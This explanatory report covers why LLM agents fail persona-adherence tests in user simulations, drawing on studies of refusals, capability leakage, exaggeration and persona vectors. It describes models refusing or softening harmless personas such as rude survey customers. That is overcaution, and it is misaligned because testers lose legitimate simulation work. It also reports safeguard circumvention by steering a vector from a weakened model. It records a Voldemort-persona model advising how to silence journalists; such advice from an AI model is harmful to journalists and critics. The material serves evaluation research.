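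The full-pass rate and the average share of checks passed are both worth reporting. The full-pass rate is more useful to a product tester who needs a simulated customer to be right about diet, budget and language at once. The average share shows how much of the persona remains when the agent fails. GPT-5.6 Luna passed every check in 42.0% of the multi-trait tasks, some checks in another 41.3%, and none in about one task in six.

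### A model report

The entries below describe Li and colleagues' probe of Claude Opus 4.8. The intervals are calculated from their published counts, assuming independent trials.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and persona | Claude Opus 4.8 with a full persona |
| Traits | Seven of writing style and three of coding style |
| Rule for suppression | The opposite pole had to appear |
| Denominator | 400 trials, with five per arm in each of 40 cells |
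| Positive arm | 185 of 200, 92.5% (88 to 95%) |
| Negative arm | 181 of 200, 90.5% (86 to 94%) |
| Discrimination score | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.87) |
| Survey | 96 of 100 (90 to 98%) |
| Chat | 92 of 100 (85 to 96%) |
| Website | 95 of 100 (89 to 98%) |
| Desktop application | 83 of 100 (74 to 89%) |
| Weakest result | Rude personas on the desktop, 0 of 5 (0 to 43%) |
| Default behaviour | Not measured |
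| Judge | Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the declared pole; no human labels |
| Repeat runs | None with the same model |

A tester who publishes a table like this should also release the result of every trial, labelled by persona, task, arm and setting. Other researchers can then group the trials differently, change the denominator or apply a looser rule for suppression without running the agents again.

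## Finding out why a test failed

A cell with no successes shows that the agents did not behave as declared, but the remedy depends on the cause. A longer task may help an agent that stopped too early, but it won't help one trained not to be rude. The tester should first check that the persona reached the model and that the judge read the record correctly, then read the failed trials. The agent may have stopped early, shown neither pole of the trait, shown the wrong one, refused, or talked in character but then made a choice that contradicted the persona.

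Giving the failed tasks to another model also helps. Of the 1,086 chat and website tasks that Huang and colleagues ran with 18 models, GPT-6 Astra failed 166. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 89 of those, and even GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weakest models, passed 44. The tasks that either model passed were therefore feasible, and their personas contained enough information. GPT-6 Astra might also have passed some of them on a second attempt, so the tester should rerun the original model too.

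Four versions of a failed task can narrow down the cause further. Suppose a verbose persona keeps giving short answers:

| Run | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Direct command to ramble, with no persona | The model can produce the behaviour |
| One-line persona, "a long-winded person" | The model can infer the behaviour from a description |
| Full persona, with a reminder of the trait in the task | The rest of the profile doesn't prevent the behaviour |
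| Full persona and the ordinary task | The agent applies the trait without a reminder |

The first run that fails shows where to look. If the agent rambles in the first two runs but not in the third, another part of the profile is probably competing with the trait. If only the last run fails, the agent probably overlooked the trait.

### The run ended before the trait could show

An agent can fail a test for humour or storytelling because it writes too little to show the trait. An agent that submits a one-line product review has little chance to be funny, whatever its persona. Li and colleagues attribute some of the weak website results in their 400-trial probe to agents that stopped early or produced truncated text.

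Truncation fits GPT-5.6 Sol's failures better than those of Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 95 of 100 website trials. Two of Opus 4.8's five failures came from personas meant to avoid storytelling, and Li and colleagues attribute those to the model's habit of giving concrete examples. Truncation could therefore explain at most three of its failures.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 32 website trials. Five involved the long-winded personas, which failed in every setting. Without those personas, it succeeded in 68 of 95 website trials (72%), compared with 91 of 95 in the survey (96%) and 82 of 95 in chat (86%). Something about the website tasks therefore lowered its success rate, and early stopping is a plausible cause. Comparing the lengths of the failed and successful records would be a first test.

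When truncation causes a failure, the record is typically short and shows neither pole of the trait, in both arms. Truncation can also create false successes if suppression only requires the trait to be absent. For example, an empty review contains no emoji, so it would pass a test for suppressing emoji.

To confirm the cause, the tester can rerun the same personas with a task that needs more output, such as a review of at least 150 words. If success rises in both arms, the original task was too short. This doesn't work for terseness, because a minimum length dictates the behaviour under test, so the tester can add more questions instead.

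### The default outweighs the persona

GPT-5.6 Sol didn't ramble in any of the 20 trials, so Li and colleagues tried two follow-up runs. In the first, they changed the task prompt to invite longer answers, and the model wrote only marginally more. In the second, they changed the personas, because the original long-winded ones also had traits such as bluntness and a dislike of detail. The new personas' other traits suited a talkative person, but the model still didn't ramble.

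These runs make it less likely that the task discouraged long answers or that conflicting traits suppressed them. The remaining explanations are that the model's tendency to answer concisely outweighs the persona, or that it can't ramble convincingly. Telling the model to ramble, without giving it a persona, would show which is right. If it rambles, a more forceful persona description might work; otherwise, the tester needs another model for talkative customers.

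When a model's default behaviour outweighs the persona, the test usually fails in one arm, across several settings, with output that resembles the no-persona run. The trait may also be weak because the persona contains too much else. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer persona descriptions made personas behave more alike, and that the models' internal representations of the personas also moved closer together. The size of the effect depended on the attributes, so a trait that works in a one-line persona may not work in a full profile.

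### Training opposes the pole

Developers train assistants to be courteous, honest and helpful, but some personas require the opposite. Unlike an ordinary default such as brevity, this training may make the model refuse or soften the required behaviour even when the user asks for it directly.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Too Good to be Bad*, using 800 fictional characters in four equal groups. The groups were moral paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. Each model received a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to play the character as an expert actor. Other language models then looked for inconsistencies and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

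*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

Here *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the highest single severity and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke. One inconsistency of severity 3 in four turns gives 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The total drop of 0.59 equals about one extra severity point per character. Most of it occurred between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so selfishness seems to have been a bigger obstacle than malice. Among the models with reported figures, that drop ranged from 0.24 for DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Changing the prompt from "you are the character" to "you are playing the role" made almost no difference, and letting models reason first did not solve the problem.

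Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because models lost the most points on traits such as manipulativeness and deceit. This is plausible, but villains may also be harder to write. A convincing schemer needs a plan, and the models often replaced scheming with open aggression. Testing the same model before and after safety training would check the safety-training explanation more directly.

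*The Personality Trap* (2026) found a similar softening when models wrote personas with the highest possible neuroticism or psychoticism, a questionnaire trait that covers coldness and aggression. Neuroticism involves anxiety rather than malice, so the softening isn't limited to harmful characters.

Training only partly explains the missing rudeness in the MatrAIx desktop tasks. Li and colleagues interpret the five failures as the model declining to act against its training. But the same model could be rude in the survey and website tasks, so something about the desktop tasks must also have mattered. They also suggest that agents avoid doing things that make their own work worse, such as using single-letter variable names. Claude Opus 4.8 used such names whenever its persona called for them, so this reluctance can't be general either.

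Refusals, apologies and softened wording are the main signs that training discourages one pole of a trait, such as rudeness. A useful follow-up is to ask for a rude complaint to a colleague, then for the same complaint as a line in a play. If the model writes only the line for the play, it can be rude, but the real-world framing stops it.

### Ability leaks through

A model with the persona of a ten-year-old still has everything it learned in training. In extreme cases, the simulated pupil spontaneously solves formal algebra, which Huang and colleagues call capability intrusion. More often, the persona gets too many answers right.

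Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured this with reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They asked six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". The results were:

| Respondent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% |
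| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% |

The other two models, from Meta and Mistral, scored 96.6% and 95.6%. Prompts written entirely in Norwegian did not remove the gap.

The simulated pupils were also too similar to one another. Balog and Bakken compared the spread of individual scores using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two separate groups of real pupils differed by 0.006. The models differed from the real pupils by 0.634 to 0.773, more than random guessing did (0.518). More capable models from the same developer did slightly worse on this measure, although all scored so close to perfect on the test that there was little room for them to differ.

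The researchers then limited what the model could remember. It first read the text and wrote down statements from it, up to a fixed limit, then answered from those notes alone. This brought several models' results closer to those of real pupils. It can also help diagnose a failed test. If errors appear only when the information is removed, the persona prompt had failed to stop the model from using it.

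A model can get as many answers wrong as a pupil would without making the kinds of errors a pupil makes. A pupil may misread a word or apply the wrong rule, while a model given short notes may lack the relevant sentence. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 produced a plausible mix of students' bugs only when the prompt listed common errors and how often they occur. The model could therefore write the errors but needed to be told which ones.

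A simulated student also has to keep a mistake for as long as a real one would. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven models play a student who gave a wrong answer and then received feedback from a teacher. The models gave up their answers at nearly the same rate in every feedback condition, although feedback that addresses the mistake should change a student's mind more often than feedback that misses the point. The prompt gave them the wrong answer without the misconception behind it, so they had no reason to defend the answer. A follow-up run should state the misconception in the persona and again include some irrelevant feedback.

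*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends specifying an "epistemic boundary": the concepts and strategies the learner can use at that moment, and the gaps and misconceptions that cause their errors. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a way to enforce such a boundary, though this work is still exploratory. A second model estimates how likely someone with the persona's background would be to know a fact or method, and accepts the answer with that probability. If the estimate is 30%, it would reject about seven in ten correct answers.

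An agent's style can also reveal knowledge that its persona should lack. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. A tester should therefore check a young persona's vocabulary and mistakes as well as its score.

### The choice misses what the persona implies

Some agents chose photo-sharing and public-feed apps for the persona who is sceptical of social media. The profile doesn't mention those apps, so the agent has to infer from the persona's general attitude that they are a poor fit. It may fail to make that inference, or make it and still choose the apps most people install.

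In this kind of failure, the agent completes the task without technical errors, but the outcome suits someone else. To find the cause, the tester can copy the session just before the choice and ask the agent which of the available apps this person would avoid. If the agent names the public-feed apps, it understood the trait but did not apply it. If it doesn't, it failed to infer which apps the trait rules out. As with the restaurant orders, giving the agent an exact list to follow can rule out misplaced clicks.

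The expected choice may be open to dispute. Someone who distrusts social media might still install a photo-sharing app to see pictures of their grandchildren. Before attributing the failure to the agent, the tester should ask a few people what they expect the persona to choose.

When a task tests several traits, the individual checks help locate the failure. Among the six OpenAI models that Huang and colleagues compared on multi-trait tasks, the agent still passed at least one check in 71.2% to 87.8% of failed tasks. It had usually followed part of its persona, so the failed check is a better starting point for investigation than the whole profile.

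### Exaggeration

A persona can also have too strong an effect. A customer described as impatient may threaten to leave in every message, and an adherence test would count those trials as successes.

For example, in *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department discussing 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck damages the spinal cord. One of the seven agents, the chair, made the final decision. The researchers varied the persona prompts of the chair and its deputy between runs but kept the medical evidence the same.

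The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs with no persona, 93% with an autocratic persona and 2% with an avoidant one. Nearly all the decisions still included surgery at some point, so the difference was mostly in timing.

The medical details had little influence on either persona. Each chair made 60 decisions, three per case. Six of the cases had a borderline reason for surgery or ended without an operation in real life. The autocratic chair chose something other than immediate surgery in only about four decisions, so it must have operated immediately in at least 14 of the 18 decisions on those cases. The avoidant chair operated immediately about once in 60 decisions, although six cases had a clear reason for surgery. Real chairs with these temperaments might also lean in these directions, but they would probably give the medical details more weight. Only data from real chairs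 could show how large the effect of temperament should be.

The wording of the personas explains part of the exaggeration. The original prompts stated rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly or preferring not to operate. Bai and colleagues also wrote versions that described only personality, such as anxiety or a need to be right, and didn't mention treatment. These versions kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one, which puts the rate of immediate surgery at roughly 78% for the autocratic persona and 15% for the avoidant one.

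Rewriting rules as traits can help diagnose both exaggerated and missing behaviour. In the trait versions, the chairs still made quick decisions or ordered extra tests, but they no longer ignored warning signs, dropped backup plans or passed the decision to the family. Those three behaviours had depended on explicit instructions. The researchers suggest that alignment training may be the reason, since all three would make care worse.

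An agent can answer consistently and still exaggerate its persona. The three runs of a case agreed in 50% of cases with no persona, and in 85% to 90% with an autocratic or avoidant persona. But Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, did not rise. The runs agreed more often mainly because the chair kept giving the same answer regardless of the case.

### Evidence from inside the models

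In the follow-up runs above, researchers infer the cause of a failure from what the agent writes or does. With an open-weight model, they can also inspect the weights and activations to test whether the model contains a trait that its persona doesn't elicit.

To build a persona vector, researchers prompt the model to show a trait, then prompt it not to, and subtract the average activations (the model's internal numerical states):

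*v* = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

The result, *v*, is a direction in the model's activations that is linked to the trait. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes usually strengthens the trait, even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

Zeng and colleagues used this method in July 2026 to sort 53 traits in two open-weight models. A natural trait is strong by default, and a steerable one starts weaker and gets stronger when the researchers add the vector. They called a trait intractable if it was weak by default and stayed weak, or if they couldn't extract a usable vector.

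| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General (19) | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Primary teacher's manner (8) | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

The table leaves out one general trait for gpt-oss-20b, "evil", because the model refused to write the examples needed for the vector.

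The defaults closely matched professional norms. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 therapist traits as desirable. Six of those, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. The only mismatch was an exploratory manner, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles. In Qwen3-8B, hyperbole and impoliteness were among the five traits that increased most. That model can produce rude text, so if it stays polite when given a rude persona, inability is probably not the reason.

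A model can contain a behaviour even if it refuses to show it, as the trait "evil" illustrates. Zeng and colleagues took the vector for this trait from a modified version of gpt-oss-20b with weaker safeguards and added it to the original. At the most effective setting, a judge gave the original model's answers an average evil score of 61.6 out of 100. The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have scored near 0 or 100. In some of the refusals, the model's written reasoning mentioned where the answer was heading and then changed direction.

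Two traits can also interfere with each other. The researchers added vectors for two traits at once to Qwen3-8B, covering all 171 pairs of the general traits. In 40 pairs, all made up of steerable traits, both traits became much weaker than they were alone. This suggests one reason a persona with several unusual traits might fail, although adding vectors is not the same as describing the traits in a prompt.

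A tester without access to a model's activations can still learn much of this from a no-persona run. The default score alone predicted the category of 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of that agreement was guaranteed, because the category definitions use the default score.

The audit covered two fairly small models, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers as well as Qwen3-8B's. Zeng and colleagues also didn't add random vectors of the same size, which would have shown how much of the change came simply from disturbing the model.

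### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

If a prompt fails, the tester can try to give the model the persona through examples or fine-tuning (further training on text in the persona's voice). Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Personascope*. They measured how firmly the model identified as a character and, separately, how much more harmful or misaligned its answers became. The characters were Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a harmless control, Curie.

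GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort after reading examples of Voldemort's life, after fine-tuning, and with a two-sentence system prompt. But it gave very different answers under the three methods when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. After reading the examples, it refused to help. After fine-tuning, it suggested finding compromising material about the journalists, and with the system prompt it suggested turning the public against them. The model's claim to be the character therefore didn't predict what it would do.

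The system prompt worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on all the identity measures for Voldemort and Stalin, the two characters the researchers fine-tuned. Fine-tuning caused more harmful behaviour on a few other measures. A reader of the post doubted that prompts are generally as effective as fine-tuning, citing research in which fine-tuned personas held up much better under adversarial questions.

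How well a persona prompt works depends partly on the model. With the same Voldemort prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 for depth of identity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Claude rarely refused questions about its identity, but it often answered as an assistant rather than as Voldemort. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely reason.

The choice of questions also affected the scores. One measure of whether Voldemort gave an in-character justification for his impossible knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones. Most results come from only eight samples per question, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

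In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether role-playing changes more than a model's output. They gave models historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, and tested claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to estimate whether the model internally represented each claim as true.

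Ordinary fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's results. The fine-tuned Darwin said that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but when the user replied that many experts disagreed, he backed down and said that physics was beyond his competence. Character training, a more extensive method that trains the model on a written description of its character and on its own reflections, produced a firmer commitment. In Llama 3.3 70B, it also moved the internal representation of the claims towards "true". The probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds, so it doesn't directly measure belief.

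Testers should challenge a persona before concluding that one method of instilling it works better than another. Fine-tuning also needs a control, a model trained in the same way but without the trait, because further training can change behaviour even when the trait isn't involved. An adherence rate applies only to personas instilled by the method tested.

### Defect or safeguard

A model's refusal to show a pole can be a defect in a simulator or a safeguard that works as its developer intended.

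A company that tests a support chatbot on unfailingly polite simulated customers won't find out how it handles abuse, and its estimates of customer satisfaction may be too high. Yi and colleagues found that models portray egoists weakly, which is a wider problem because ordinary customers are often selfish. They haggle, exaggerate a fault to get a refund or leave out facts that hurt their case.

The case for treating a model's resistance to a persona as a safeguard is stronger when the output could harm someone outside the test. Speaking as Voldemort, GPT-4.1 gave advice about silencing journalists that a real official could use. A model can't verify that the person who wrote the persona is running a test, so resisting such characters protects people even if it spoils some legitimate simulations.

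However, the resistance only loosely matches whether a behaviour is harmful. Berczi and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted all four characters only shallowly, including the harmless Curie. Claude Opus 4.8 would be rude in a survey but not in a desktop application, where the rudeness was part of the same harmless test. A well-aimed safeguard would allow both and still block advice on intimidating journalists.

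If a trait would be harmless in any user, its absence is best treated as a defect, even if safety training caused it. The tester can try another model or reword the persona, then run both arms again. When the behaviour is dangerous, such as manipulating a vulnerable person, the tester shouldn't keep rewording the persona until the safeguard fails. Scripted messages or human actors can supply the behaviour instead. In either case, listing refusals separately lets readers see which kinds of people the simulation leaves out.
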